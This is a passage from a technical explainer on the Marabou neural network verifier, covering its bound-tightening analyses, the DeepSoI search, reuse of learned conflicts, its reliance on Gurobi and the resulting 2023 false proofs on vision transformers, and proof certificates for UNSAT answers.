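These constraints make y at least as large as both inputs. To be their maximum, y must also equal one of them, so s₁ or s₂ must be 0. The solver can therefore choose the case y = x₁ by lowering the upper bound of s₁ to 0, without changing the equations.

Suppose x₁ lies between 0 and 4 and x₂ between 3 and 6. Then y lies between 3 and 6, and s₁ between 0 and 6. Once the solver lowers the upper bound of s₁ to 0, y equals x₁, and bound tightening narrows both to the range 3 to 4. Since s₂ cannot be negative, x₂ cannot exceed 4 either. To undo the split, the solver restores the old bounds.

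The same idea works for a = ReLU(b) with a single auxiliary variable, s = a − b. s is 0 when the ReLU is active, and a is 0 when it is inactive.

According to Wu and colleagues, this change cut the simplex engine's running time by over 50 percent. It also saves a lot of memory, since the solver no longer copies the table at every split. However, the linear problem is larger from the start, because it includes auxiliary variables even for constraints that the solver never splits.

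The preprocessor also repeatedly tightens bounds over all the constraints. The early version did this too, but the step took up much of the running time on some queries. A better data structure made the step about 60 times faster, though a query runs much faster overall only if this step was its bottleneck.

Once tightening leaves a constraint with only one possible case, the preprocessor replaces it with a linear constraint. It then merges variables that must be equal and removes those with a fixed value. This renumbers the variables, so Marabou records which new number belongs to which old one, which it needs to report a counterexample in the user's original variables.

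### Seven analyses of the layers

The network-level reasoner is also new in version 2.0. It offers seven ways to tighten bounds:

1. Interval bound propagation passes a numerical range for each node from layer to layer.
2. Symbolic bound propagation is the technique from ReluVal that the 2019 version already used.
3. DeepPoly/CROWN analysis gives each node a linear upper and lower bound, even if a ReLU could still be active or inactive, and traces these bounds back to the inputs.
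4. LP-based tightening looks for the smallest and largest value that a node can take in a linear approximation of the network.
5. Forward-backward analysis also works backwards from the constraints on the outputs.
6. MILP-based tightening resembles LP-based tightening but represents the ReLUs exactly.
7. Iterative propagation tries to fix individual ReLUs as active or inactive, and uses each success to help fix others.

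Marabou runs the DeepPoly/CROWN analysis by default. The double name comes from two papers that proposed very similar methods. Analyses 4 to 7 require Gurobi, an external solver.

The network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) shows what the default analysis can achieve. With x between −1 and 1, the 2019 search needed several repairs and a case split to rule out values of y from 1.5 to 2. DeepPoly/CROWN instead uses the sloping upper edge of the triangle that Ehlers placed around each ReLU:

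- a₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2
- a₂ ≤ (−x + 1)/2

Adding the two inequalities cancels x and leaves y ≤ 1. The query is therefore UNSAT, and the solver does not have to start its search.

On larger networks, computing bounds once rarely resolves the whole problem, so the reasoner runs again at every new search state, using the latest bounds, and passes its results back to the search. Because each analysis is repeated, its running time matters. LP-based tightening may have to solve two linear programs for every node it examines, so it is worthwhile only if it saves many splits. The reasoner can reduce this work by running the network on specific inputs.

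### DeepSoI replaces the repairs

If the bounds don't settle the query, the solver searches for a solution. In Reluplex, simplex steps and repairs could keep undoing each other until the solver made a split. *Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities* (Wu, Zeljić and colleagues, 2022) proposed DeepSoI to avoid such cycles. DeepSoI adapts an established optimisation method of adding up the amounts by which the current values violate the constraints and then trying to reduce the total to 0.

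DeepSoI first replaces every undecided ReLU with the triangle from Planet, which leaves a linear problem. If this problem has a solution, DeepSoI calculates the error of each ReLU from its input b and output a:

error = min(a − b, a)

For a ReLU with input b and output a, the term a − b is 0 if the output is correct for an active ReLU, and a is 0 if it is correct for an inactive one. Neither term can be negative inside the triangle, so the error is 0 exactly when a = ReLU(b). The cost is the sum of the errors of all the ReLUs. Any values that satisfy the linear problem at a cost of 0 also solve the query.

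Simplex can minimise only linear formulas, and the minimum in the error is not linear. DeepSoI therefore guesses which of the two terms to count for each ReLU, which makes the cost linear. There are far too many possible guesses to try them all, so it searches among them at random:

1. Start with the guess that matches the first solution of the linear problem, and find its lowest possible cost.
2. Pick a ReLU at random and switch to its other term.
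3. Find the lowest cost under the new guess.
4. Keep the new guess if the cost has not risen. If it has, keep the guess only with a certain probability, which is lower for larger rises.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the cost is 0, which means SAT, or until the number of rejected guesses reaches a limit.

This is the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a common random search method that favours low costs. With the settings in the 2022 paper, the solver accepts a guess that raises the cost by 0.1 about 37 percent of the time, and one that raises it by 0.5 less than 1 percent of the time. Occasionally accepting a higher cost lets the search escape a guess that is better than all its neighbours but still has errors.

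In the small network, suppose x lies between −1 and 1 and the query requires y to be between 0.8 and 1. Simplex might start with x = 0, a₁ = 0.5 and a₂ = 0.3. These values lie within the triangles, but both ReLUs should output 0, so the cost is 0.8. DeepSoI treats a ReLU with input 0 as active, so it first tries to minimize (a₁ − b₁) + (a₂ − b₂). Since b₁ and b₂ cancel, this sum equals y and cannot fall below 0.8.

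Suppose DeepSoI switches the second ReLU to its inactive term. The cost becomes y − x, and simplex can reduce it to 0 with x = 0.8, a₁ = 0.8 and a₂ = 0. The solver then returns SAT without having made any splits.

Every DeepSoI step keeps the linear constraints satisfied, unlike a Reluplex repair. If a solution exists, the chance of finding it approaches certainty as the random search continues, but there is no known limit on how long that might take. Proving UNSAT this way would usually take too many guesses to be feasible. The solver therefore stops early, after two rejected guesses in most of the 2022 experiments, makes a case split, and runs DeepSoI again on the smaller problem. Because the splits eventually cover every case, the whole procedure remains complete.

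The random search also helps the solver decide which ReLU to split on. Each time DeepSoI tries switching a ReLU, it records how much the lowest cost changes. The ReLU's score is a running average of these changes, with the latest change given a weight of one half in the 2022 settings. In the example, the cost changed by 0.8, so the second ReLU's score would rise from 0 to 0.4. The solver splits on the ReLU with the highest score, since fixing it should either bring the solver closer to a solution or make the case easier to rule out. The scores are unreliable at first, so the solver uses a different rule for the first few levels of the search tree.

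### How much DeepSoI helps

Wu and colleagues tested DeepSoI on 990 queries, 90 for each of eleven image networks. The networks recognise digits, everyday objects or traffic signs, or estimate an aircraft's position on a taxiway. Each run had one thread and an hour of processor time.

| Method | Queries solved |
|---|---|
| Linear problem and case splits, without DeepSoI | 463 |
| MILP | 673 |
| DeepSoI with an older splitting rule | 711 |
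| DeepSoI with the new splitting rule, but a greedier random search | 721 |
| DeepSoI with the new splitting rule | 730 |

All five methods started from the same DeepPoly bounds, so most of the increase from 463 to 711 must come from DeepSoI, with much less from the new splitting rule. DeepSoI helped most on one of the taxiway networks, where it raised the number of solved queries from 2 to 70 with the older splitting rule. It was slower on an easier traffic-sign network, where the method without it solved all 90 queries in 2,435 seconds and DeepSoI with the new rule took 15,238.

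These figures do not directly measure the change from Reluplex to DeepSoI. The method that solved 463 queries is not the Reluplex procedure, because it does not repair ReLUs. Most of the experiments also used Gurobi to solve the linear problems instead of Marabou's own simplex solver. In 2024, Wu and colleagues wrote that DeepSoI consistently outperforms the Reluplex procedure in practice, but they did not publish a test of that change alone.

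One of the 2022 experiments did use Marabou's own simplex solver. It covered 360 queries and varied the number of rejected guesses allowed before a split. Raising the limit from one to six increased SAT answers from 192 to 207, while UNSAT answers fell only slightly, from 91 to 89.

A longer random search could even speed up proofs. On UNSAT queries that the solver completed at every setting, the average number of search states fell from 12,948 with a limit of one to 5,586 with a limit of four. Wu and colleagues attribute this drop to useful bounds that simplex derives during the random search. The average time was lowest with a limit of three, at 84 seconds, versus 98 with a limit of one and 188 with a limit of six.

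With an hour per query, Marabou solved 730 of the 990 queries, while ERAN, one of the leading verifiers at the time, solved 663. ERAN solved more when the time limit was below about 30 seconds. Marabou's DeepSoI procedure spends more time at each search state, which wastes effort on easy queries.

Marabou's greatest strength in these tests was finding counterexamples. AutoAttack is a program that looks for small changes to an image that mislead a classifier, but it cannot prove that none exist. Wu and colleagues ran it on 120 combinations of a digit image and a network, then used Marabou to look for smaller changes that also misled the network. Marabou found a smaller change in 53 percent of the cases and reduced the size of the change by an average of 26 percent.

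### Undoing splits automatically

To undo a split, the solver needs the bounds and the status of every ReLU (active, inactive or undecided) from before the split. Version 2.0 stores this information in data structures modelled on those of CVC4, one of the general-purpose SMT solvers originally compared with Reluplex.

These data structures have numbered levels. The solver moves up a level when it makes a split and down when it backtracks. Suppose a ReLU's input lies between −5 and 5 at level 0. Making the ReLU active moves the solver to level 1 and raises the lower bound to 0. When the solver backtracks to level 0, the lower bound automatically returns to −5.

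The developers no longer have to write code to save and restore each item, which simplifies the program. They also introduced these data structures to prepare for clause learning, in which a solver records combinations of cases that cannot occur.

### The refinement loop for sigmoid and tanh

For sigmoid and tanh, Marabou can use a form of counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR). It starts with linear constraints that loosely bound the curve. If these constraints have no solution, the answer is UNSAT. If they do, Marabou checks the solution against the real function. Where the values do not match, it adds constraints that exclude the false solution and runs the solver again.

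Suppose the input x of a sigmoid lies between 0 and 4. The sigmoid rises from 0.5 to about 0.982 on this range. Its curve lies above the straight line between these endpoints, so the first approximation can use that line as a lower bound. The solver might then return the point x = 2, y = 0.741 on this line, although the sigmoid of 2 is about 0.881.

To exclude this point, Marabou can replace the line with two shorter ones that meet the curve at x = 2. If the false solution had been above the curve, say at y = 0.95, a tangent at x = 2 would have excluded it. Each correction brings the approximation closer to the curve near the false solution, and the approximation can stay rough elsewhere. A piecewise-linear search is guaranteed to end, but that guarantee does not cover this loop of repeated corrections.

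### Two parallel modes

Version 2.0 can use several processors in two ways. One is the split-and-conquer mode, which continues the divide-and-conquer mode of 2019. By default, it divides the input ranges if the network has at most ten inputs, and otherwise splits on piecewise-linear constraints. This avoids the poor results the earlier version had when it divided images by their pixels.

In the new portfolio mode, every processor works on the whole query with a different random seed, and the search ends when one of them reaches a definite answer. DeepSoI makes random choices, so one run may find a solution long before the others. The mode probably helps less with UNSAT queries, because each run has to rule out every case by itself.

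The 2022 experiments also included a more varied portfolio, which ran DeepSoI with the old and new splitting rules side by side. It solved 742 of the 990 queries, compared with 711 and 730 for the two rules alone, though it used twice as many processors. In 2024, the developers were still working on letting users set up such portfolios.

### Reusing work from earlier queries

Many tasks involve a series of similar queries. For example, a program finds the largest change that an image classifier can withstand by trying different limits one after another. Marabou 2.0 solves each query from scratch. Its developers planned to add incremental solving, which would let a user add constraints, solve the query, and remove the constraints without starting over.

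*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis, Haoze Wu and Katz, 2026) describes a version of Marabou that records a conflict whenever it finds that a combination of ReLU cases is impossible. It can reuse this conflict in later queries on the same network.

Suppose each pixel may change by up to 0.05, and Marabou finds that no counterexample has ReLU 3 active and ReLU 8 inactive. This conflict also holds for a limit of 0.03, because the smaller range lies within the larger one, but it may not hold for a limit of 0.1. A conflict always remains valid if the new query allows only inputs and outputs that the old one allowed.

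Marabou passes the conflicts to CaDiCaL, a SAT solver, and at each search state also passes it the ReLU cases fixed so far. For example, CaDiCaL can deduce from a conflict that if ReLU 3 is active, ReLU 8 must be too, which may save a split. If the fixed cases already include a whole conflict, Marabou can abandon that state immediately.

Elsaleh and colleagues tested this on three tasks:

| Task | Without reuse | With reuse |
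|---|---|---|
| Largest safe change to a digit image, 1,000 images | 160 solved, average 315.6 seconds | 185 solved, average 233.5 seconds |
| Queries about a spacecraft docking system, divided by input range, 491 queries | 489 solved, average 84.1 seconds | 491 solved, average 43.9 seconds |
| Small set of pixels that guarantees the classification of a traffic sign, 70 images | average 848.5 pixels | average 844.2 pixels |

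Reusing old conflicts nearly halved the average time on the spacecraft queries, although it led to an average of only 1.7 deductions per attempt. So few deductions may have saved this much time because a single deduction near the top of the search tree can remove a large part of the tree.

The table leaves out queries that could not benefit from reuse. Another 189 spacecraft queries needed no division, but Marabou solved each within five seconds, so they would hardly change the total time. The omission matters more for the traffic signs, because 930 of the 1,000 images produced no conflicts that later queries could use. Even on the other 70, the final sets of pixels were almost the same size with or without reuse, although the version with reuse tended to shrink them faster after about the first 20 seconds.

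The conflicts may include ReLU cases that did not contribute to the contradiction, so they apply less often than they could. Finding the smallest conflict would take extra time, and Elsaleh and colleagues leave this for later work.

Their version also has the planned push and pop operations for adding and removing constraints. Marabou can now keep the encoded network and change only the constraints on its inputs and outputs. The packaged version 2.0.0 lacks these features because it is older.

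### Version 2.0 against an early version

To measure the overall improvement, Wu and colleagues ran version 2.0 and an early version of Marabou on 745 problems. Each run had one core, 8 GB of memory and a limit of one hour. The problems came from four applications:

- 260 queries about infinite loops in a robot's behaviour (Alternating Loop)
- 150 queries about recognising traffic signs in haze (DeepCert)
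- 235 queries about patterns of active and inactive nodes in the ACAS Xu networks (NAP)
- 100 explanations of how a network classifies a digit, each of which calls Marabou many times (VeriX)

Version 2.0 was at least twice as fast on 428 of the 745 problems and at least ten times as fast on 263. Its median peak memory use was 57 MB, compared with 604 MB for the early version.

The gains varied between applications. Every DeepCert query ran at least six times as fast, and one went from 3,367 seconds to 24. The VeriX explanations typically ran two to three times as fast, but most needed slightly more memory, about 528 MB instead of 502. Roughly 190 of the NAP queries timed out with both versions, so they can't be used to compare their speed.

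Neither version used Gurobi, so the improvement comes from Marabou's own code. But the test compared two complete programs, so it cannot show how much of the gain is due to DeepSoI, the new bound analyses or the rewritten constraints. It could include only problems that the early version could read, which excludes the ten new constraint types, and it ran on a single core, so it did not test the parallel modes. The improvement, though large, also does not show whether Marabou is fast compared with other verifiers.

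Some queries became much slower:

| Query | Answer | Early version | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating Loop, id393.ep97199 | SAT | 0.2 seconds | 43.0 seconds |
| Alternating Loop, id73.ep74469 | SAT | 23.7 seconds | 308.8 seconds |
| Alternating Loop, id67.ep87611 | UNSAT | 29.7 seconds | 50.7 seconds |
| NAP, cls3.id112 | SAT | 160.5 seconds | 3,146.8 seconds |
| NAP, cls3.id158 | SAT | 49.0 seconds | timeout |
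| NAP, cls4.id234 | SAT | 15.6 seconds | timeout |

The worst slowdowns were on SAT queries, where solving time depends heavily on luck. A solver can stop as soon as it finds one solution, so a different search order may shorten or lengthen the run by an hour. Luck also sometimes helped version 2.0, which took 0.5 seconds on a loop query that had taken the early version 1,763 seconds. Version 2.0 solved about 40 of the NAP queries, against about ten for the early version, but timed out on at least seven that the early version had solved.

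## What does Marabou use Gurobi for, and what does it gain and lose?

Marabou works without Gurobi, but a user with a Gurobi licence can compile the two together. Marabou can then use Gurobi to tighten bounds, to solve the linear problems inside DeepSoI, or to take over the search. This can save a lot of time, but it makes the answer depend on a closed-source commercial program. In 2023, Marabou with Gurobi certified false properties of vision transformers, and the cause is still unclear.

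### One ReLU, exact and relaxed

Gurobi has no knowledge of neural networks, so Marabou has to translate the query into constraints that it accepts. Suppose bound tightening has shown that a ReLU's input b lies between l and u, with l < 0 < u. The standard exact encoding of the output a adds a variable d, which must be 0 or 1:

- a ≥ 0
- a ≥ b
- a ≤ u·d
- a ≤ b − l·(1 − d)

With l = −1 and u = 2, the last two lines become a ≤ 2d and a ≤ b + 1 − d. If d = 1, then a ≤ b and a ≥ b, so a = b and the ReLU is active. If d = 0, then a = 0 and b ≤ 0, so the ReLU is inactive.

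The convex relaxation lets d take any value between 0 and 1. The first line then gives d ≥ a/2, and substituting this into the second gives a ≤ 2(b + 1)/3, which is the sloping edge of the triangle that Ehlers used in Planet. At b = 0, the relaxation allows outputs up to 2/3, although the correct output is 0.

Loose bounds would make this relaxation almost useless, as they probably did in the 2017 comparison between Reluplex and Gurobi. Marabou therefore tightens the bounds before it writes the encoding.

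All eight piecewise-linear constraint types have an exact encoding. The other four types (sigmoid, tanh, softmax and products of two variables) have only a relaxation, according to Wu and colleagues' paper on version 2.0. For a product z = x·y with x and y between 0 and 1, the usual linear constraints are z ≥ 0, z ≥ x + y − 1, z ≤ x and z ≤ y. At x = y = 0.5, they allow any z from 0 to 0.5, although the true value is 0.25.

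If a query fixes x and y at 0.5 and requires z ≥ 0.6, the relaxation has no solution, so the real query has none either and UNSAT is correct. If the query requires z ≥ 0.4, the relaxation has a solution but the real query doesn't. A solution of the relaxation is therefore only a candidate. Marabou can report SAT if the network produces those values, but otherwise the query remains undecided.

### Tightening bounds

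Four of the seven analyses in the network-level reasoner need Gurobi. To see what they can add, suppose two copies of the ReLU above receive the same input, and the next node subtracts one output from the other. The result is always 0, but most methods cannot deduce this:

| Method | Range found for the difference |
|---|---|
| Interval bounds | −2 to 2 |
| DeepPoly/CROWN | −1 to 1 |
| LP-based tightening | −2/3 to 2/3 |
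| MILP-based tightening | exactly 0 |

DeepPoly/CROWN keeps only one lower bound for each ReLU, which here is a ≥ b. The LP also keeps a ≥ 0, which narrows the range. The MILP allows only outputs that a ReLU can produce, so both copies must agree.

The extra precision takes a lot of computation, because each MILP bound requires solving an optimisation problem with its own case splits, and a large network has thousands of nodes. When Wu and colleagues tested DeepSoI in 2022, they left LP- and MILP-based preprocessing out of their MILP baseline because it made the results worse on their benchmarks.

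Iterative propagation simplifies the query before the main search begins by trying to fix the phase of each ReLU, one at a time. Wu and colleagues introduced it in their 2020 work on parallel solving and describe it as highly parallelizable, so parallel computing can reduce the waiting time.

### Solving the linear problems inside DeepSoI

DeepSoI repeatedly minimises a linear objective over the same linear constraints. Either Marabou's own simplex engine or Gurobi can do this. Only the objective changes from one guess to the next, so the solver can continue from its previous solution.

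Only one 2022 experiment used the native engine. With a limit of two rejected guesses, Marabou solved 289 of 360 queries (80 percent) about a small digit classifier and a taxiway network. In the main experiment, DeepSoI with Gurobi and the same limit solved 81 percent of the queries on those two networks with the older splitting rule and 88 percent with the new one.

This comparison is rough because the queries came from the same distributions but were not the same set, and the native run split the ReLUs in a fixed order. Still, nothing in it suggests that the native engine is impractically slow on networks of this size (512 and 688 ReLUs). A proper test would change only the linear solver.

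### Handing over the whole query

With the `--milp` option, Marabou preprocesses the query, tightens the bounds, and then passes the whole problem to Gurobi as one MILP. Gurobi chooses which ReLUs to split on, and Marabou does not use DeepSoI.

The 2022 results for this approach and for DeepSoI differ from network to network (90 queries each):

| Network | ReLUs | Solved by MILP | Solved by DeepSoI |
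|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 1 | 512 | 77 | 70 |
| Digits 2 | 1,024 | 29 | 31 |
| Digits 3 | 1,536 | 23 | 35 |
| Taxiway 1 | 688 | 90 | 89 |
| Taxiway 2 | 2,048 | 40 | 71 |
| Taxiway 3 | 2,752 | 89 | 88 |
| Objects, base | 1,226 | 76 | 73 |
| Objects, wide | 4,804 | 38 | 42 |
| Objects, deep | 5,196 | 30 | 51 |
| Traffic signs 1 | 600 | 90 | 90 |
| Traffic signs 2 | 2,784 | 90 | 90 |
| Total | | 673 | 730 |

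Both methods used Gurobi, so the table compares search methods rather than linear solvers. DeepSoI did better on most of the larger networks, but size alone does not explain the results, since the two methods almost tied on the largest taxiway network. Neither method was consistently faster: the MILP took 2,541 seconds in total on the first traffic-sign network and DeepSoI took 15,238, but on the second the MILP took 23,613 seconds and DeepSoI 10,426.

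Wu and colleagues say they offer the mode because results like this show that Gurobi and Marabou's own search can be complementary. They cite the 2022 paper and a 2021 paper on optimising functions represented by ReLU networks. The table supports this only modestly. Someone who knew in advance which method was better for each network would have solved 742 queries, 12 more than with DeepSoI alone. Choosing separately for each query might gain more, and a user with a spare processor can easily find out by running both.

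### The vision transformer error

The most serious problem with Gurobi emerged after the 2023 verification competition. The α,β-CROWN team, which develops a rival verifier, had contributed a benchmark with two vision transformers (ViTs), image classifiers whose attention layers contain softmax functions and products of variables. For each of the 200 queries, a verifier had to determine whether changing every colour value in a small photograph by up to 1/255 could change the classification.

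In *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)*, Brix, Bak and colleagues (2023) credited Marabou with proofs for all 200 queries and α,β-CROWN with 79. The α,β-CROWN team then discovered that Marabou's results were unsound. For these networks, Marabou had calculated DeepPoly-style bounds and passed the rest of the problem to Gurobi. The Marabou team explained in a footnote to its entry that Gurobi could report "Infeasible" on benchmarks where counterexamples were expected, and that they were working on the issue.

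The competition's scoring could not detect this, because an UNSAT answer counted as wrong only if another tool produced a valid counterexample, and the α,β-CROWN team had removed the images for which an attack program could find one. A program that answered UNSAT to everything would have received full marks. The 79 properties that α,β-CROWN also proved probably hold, but Marabou's answers are not evidence of whether the other 121 do.

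The error affected the ranking. Marabou came second with 594.1 points, ahead of PyRAT with 585.5 and NeuralSAT with 547.0, but it would have been fourth without the 100 points it got from the ViT benchmark. Brix and colleagues noted beside the ViT results that they might update them later. In the paper on version 2.0, Wu and colleagues still listed 594 solved instances (the count is close to the score by coincidence) and did not mention that 200 of them were in doubt.

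Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built *SoundnessBench* to test for such errors directly. They trained 26 small networks to misclassify chosen inputs while classifying the surrounding inputs correctly. They kept only the 206 of these planted counterexamples that strong attack programs failed to find. A verifier that returns UNSAT for one of these queries must be wrong, and anyone can confirm this by running the network on the planted input.

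The 2023 competition version of Marabou gave 29 false proofs: 9 out of 10 on one ViT, 10 out of 10 on another, and 10 out of 10 on a convolutional network with tanh activations. It gave none on the ReLU networks. The test also revealed errors in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, which both relied on a library that miscalculated some average-pooling layers. The library's developers found and fixed the bug.

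Marabou's developers could only conjecture that something was going wrong in its interaction with Gurobi's quadratic programming engine. This suggests that the competition version passed products of variables to Gurobi unchanged, instead of using the linear relaxation described in the paper on version 2.0. The conjecture is plausible for the ViTs, but less obviously so for the tanh network, which contains no such products.

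It is also uncertain whether Gurobi is at fault. If Marabou's encoding accidentally excluded a real solution, Gurobi's report that the encoded problem is infeasible would be correct. A developer could check by running the network on one of the planted counterexamples and inserting every intermediate value into the constraints that Marabou sends to Gurobi. If any constraint clearly fails, the encoding is wrong. If they all hold, Gurobi has rejected a valid solution.

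*The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) reprinted the footnote word for word and listed the same version of the code as the year before. The entry was probably copied, so it is little evidence about whether Marabou progressed in between. Marabou did not compete on the ViT benchmark that year. The benchmark's proposers now warned that it might not reveal unsound verifiers and referred readers to the work on planted counterexamples.

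Zhou and colleagues also tested the 2024 competition version. It gave no false proofs, even on the tanh network, but it no longer supported ViTs. The competition has not retested Marabou since: *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), does not list it among the tools, and neither do Ladner and colleagues for 2026. The developers seem to have removed the danger of false proofs by dropping the feature, without finding the cause. Until they find it, users cannot rely on an UNSAT answer that Marabou obtained by sending softmax functions or products to Gurobi.

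### Licences, trust and proofs

Marabou's own code is free to use and change, but Gurobi needs a separate licence. This matters most to companies and to anyone who wants to run Marabou on many machines. Other verifiers also depend on Gurobi. In 2026, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT listed a Gurobi licence, and ACT listed one as optional. Vibecheck, which placed second that year, needed no external licence.

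Gurobi's code is also closed. If Marabou's simplex engine gives a wrong answer, a developer can follow the calculation step by step. With Gurobi, a developer can examine the input constraints and the answer, but has to rely on the company to find a fault in the code.

As with Reluplex's errors, the risk is much greater for UNSAT than for SAT. An UNSAT answer needs a proof certificate, which Marabou builds by following its own solver's steps. Wu and colleagues state that proof production works with only some of Marabou's features. They do not name Gurobi among the exceptions, but an outside program's answer of "infeasible" does not include the steps Marabou would need to record. Marabou could not have produced certificates for the ViTs in any case, because it cannot produce them for softmax or products.

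### Does Gurobi undo the reasons for a native solver?

In 2019 the developers replaced GLPK with their own solver because exchanging data with GLPK was slow, it chose values unsuitable for neural networks, and they needed access to its internal equations. By 2024 they were recommending another outside solver, Gurobi, for the best speed, so it is fair to question whether writing their own was worth the effort.

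DeepSoI makes the native engine harder to justify. Reluplex needed a simplex solver that could work with its ReLU repairs. DeepSoI puts the information about the ReLUs into the cost, so any solver that can minimise a linear cost will move towards values that satisfy them. Ordinary solvers tend to place variables at their bounds, but this is no longer much of an obstacle. The developers also used Gurobi for most of the 2022 experiments, which suggests that they did not expect their own engine to match it.

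Later evidence gives more support to the argument about internal access. Wu and colleagues concluded from the 2022 test of the native engine that DeepPoly could not replace the bounds that simplex derives during the random search, and that enabling a solver like Gurobi to reuse such bounds could be highly beneficial. Marabou therefore gained speed from Gurobi but lost information that the native engine already provided.

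Because the developers controlled the engine, they could also represent case splits as changes of bounds and record the steps needed for certificates. Both would have been possible with an outside solver, but certificates in particular would have depended on what information that solver made available. The large improvement of version 2.0 over the early version came without Gurobi.

The native engine is still worth having, though more for its proofs and its independence from Gurobi than for the speed that motivated it in 2019. Gurobi is a good choice for finding counterexamples, because the user can check them. If a safety argument rests on an UNSAT result, a slower native run that produces a certificate is better than a fast answer that can't be checked.

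## How can an answer from Marabou be checked?

A SAT answer from Marabou comes with an input, which the user can check by running it through the network. An UNSAT answer is harder to check because it covers infinitely many inputs. A rounding error or a bug could have made Marabou discard a region that contains a counterexample. In 2022, Marabou's developers added proof certificates, which record the reasoning behind an UNSAT answer so that a separate, much simpler program can check it.

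*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) explains why UNSAT answers are harder to check than SAT answers. Every SAT answer has a short proof, which is the input itself. Certificates for UNSAT answers can be very long, and it may well be impossible to give every UNSAT answer a reasonably short one. Doing so would settle whether NP equals coNP, a major open question in complexity theory.

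### Known errors and how to trace them

Marabou was under suspicion even before its false proofs of 2023. At the 2021 verification competition, several tools disagreed on the same queries or returned invalid counterexamples. *DelBugV* (Elsaleh and Katz, 2023) lists Marabou among four tools that the results gave reason to suspect. When two verifiers disagree, running the network on the reported counterexample shows which one is wrong.

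An invalid counterexample or a disagreement between two verifiers can reveal an error without showing its cause. The network may have thousands of nodes, which makes the faulty calculation hard for a developer to trace. Elsaleh and Katz, at the Hebrew University, built DelBugV to shrink the network until the error is easier to find. The tool takes the query, the faulty verifier and a second verifier for comparison. It simplifies the network step by step and keeps a change only if the faulty verifier still returns an invalid counterexample or the two verifiers still disagree.

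One kind of simplification removes a whole layer of ReLUs. DelBugV runs the network on the known counterexample, replaces every ReLU that is active there with its input, and replaces every inactive one with 0. The layer is now linear, so DelBugV can merge it with the next. In one example, three ReLUs receive the values 4, 2 and −2 when the network's input is 5. DelBugV replaces the first two ReLUs with their inputs and the third with 0, then merges the layers. The network shrinks from eight nodes to five and still returns 5 for the input 5.

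DelBugV shrank the networks by an average of 96.8 percent on queries where two of the four suspected tools disagreed. There is a small risk that a simplified query no longer triggers the bug in the first verifier but triggers a different bug in the second. Elsaleh and Katz suggest reducing this risk by using several verifiers for comparison.

DelBugV can help only after somebody has noticed an error. The planted counterexamples of Zhou and colleagues can expose unnoticed errors, and on ReLU networks they revealed none in Marabou. This is only weak evidence that the 2023 version gives no false proofs, because it proved just 7.5 percent of the ordinary queries on the networks with one convolutional layer within the 100-second limit, and a program that times out cannot give a false proof. The 2024 version proved 45 percent of them, as many as α,β-CROWN, so the lack of detected errors is stronger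 evidence for that version.

Kaulen and colleagues report that the 2025 competition, which did not include Marabou, had a benchmark of this kind, in which every query is SAT. Confirming the answer to a new query requires a proof, even if the verifier has a good record on test networks.

### Proving that linear constraints have no solution

A certificate is built from small proofs about linear constraints. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *PICID*, which describes a later tool based on Marabou, give an example with three inputs between 0 and 1 and two ReLUs. As before, each ReLU has an input b, an output a and an auxiliary variable s = a − b, which is 0 when the ReLU is active. With everything on one side, the equations are:

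1. x₁ − x₂ − b₁ = 0
2. 2x₂ + x₃ − b₂ = 0
3. a₂ − a₁ − y = 0
4. a₁ − b₁ − s₁ = 0
5. a₂ − b₂ − s₂ = 0

The query is whether y can be −2 or less. It cannot, because a₁ is at most 1 and a₂ is at least 0, so y is at least −1. Bound tightening could prove this without a split, but the example includes one to show how a proof handles cases.

Suppose the solver splits on the first ReLU and begins with the active case, so s₁ = 0. Add equations 1 and 5 and subtract the other three. Most of the variables cancel:

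x₁ − 3x₂ − x₃ + s₁ − s₂ + y = 0

To find the largest value that the left side can take, use the upper bound of each variable with a positive coefficient and the lower bound of each variable with a negative one:

1 − 0 − 0 + 0 − 0 − 2 = −1

The left side has to equal 0 but cannot exceed −1, so this case has no solution. The proof consists of the five numbers that multiply the equations, (1, −1, −1, −1, 1), which Isac and colleagues call a proof vector.

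In the inactive case, a₁ = 0, and the vector (0, 0, −1, 0, 0) is enough. It turns equation 3 into −a₂ + a₁ + y = 0, whose left side cannot exceed −2.

A variant of Farkas' lemma, a theorem about linear inequalities, guarantees that this always works. If a set of linear equations with bounds has no solution, some combination of the equations has a left side that is below 0 for all values within the bounds. Conversely, any such combination proves that there is no solution. Simplex may take thousands of steps to find the vector, but a checker only has to multiply, add and compare.

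### Recording the vectors during the search

Simplex changes its equations only by adding multiples of them to one another, so every equation it derives is a combination of the original ones. Marabou can read the coefficients of this combination from its table. If an equation leads to a contradiction, these coefficients form the proof vector.

Bound tightening makes this harder. A run may tighten bounds many thousands of times, with each new bound depending on earlier ones, and most of them may not be needed for the final contradiction. Marabou therefore stores two vectors for each variable, one justifying its current lower bound and one its current upper bound, instead of a separate proof for every step.

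Suppose x₁ is at least 2, x₂ is at most 1, and b₁ = x₁ − x₂. The solver deduces b₁ ≥ 1 and stores a vector that selects the equation b₁ = x₁ − x₂. It then considers the active case, where a₁ = b₁, and deduces a₁ ≥ 1. The new vector adds the two equations to give a₁ = x₁ − x₂. The bound on a₁ now follows directly from the bounds on x₁ and x₂, so the checker does not need the bound on b₁. If a variable's lower bound exceeds its upper bound, subtracting the lower bound's vector from the upper bound's gives the proof vector.

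Some bounds depend on the definition of ReLU as well as on the equations. In the small network, a vector can prove that b₂ = 2x₂ + x₃ cannot be negative, and the definition of ReLU then implies that the second ReLU is active and s₂ = 0. Marabou stores such a result as a lemma, with a vector for the first step and the name of a rule for the second. Later vectors can use the new bound as if it were part of the query. The checker accepts only rules from a fixed list, which had five entries for ReLU in the 2022 paper and eight by 2024.

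The certificate arranges all this in a proof tree that mirrors the search. The root holds the query, each branching point is a case split, and each leaf holds a proof that its case has no solution. The checker goes through the tree and confirms that:

- the root matches the query
- each split covers both cases of a ReLU in the query
- each lemma has a valid vector and follows a permitted rule
- each leaf leads to a contradiction

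The checker does not run simplex or decide where to split, and it never divides, which makes its arithmetic more stable. It is therefore much simpler than Marabou and easier to trust.

### Certificates for the ACAS Xu networks

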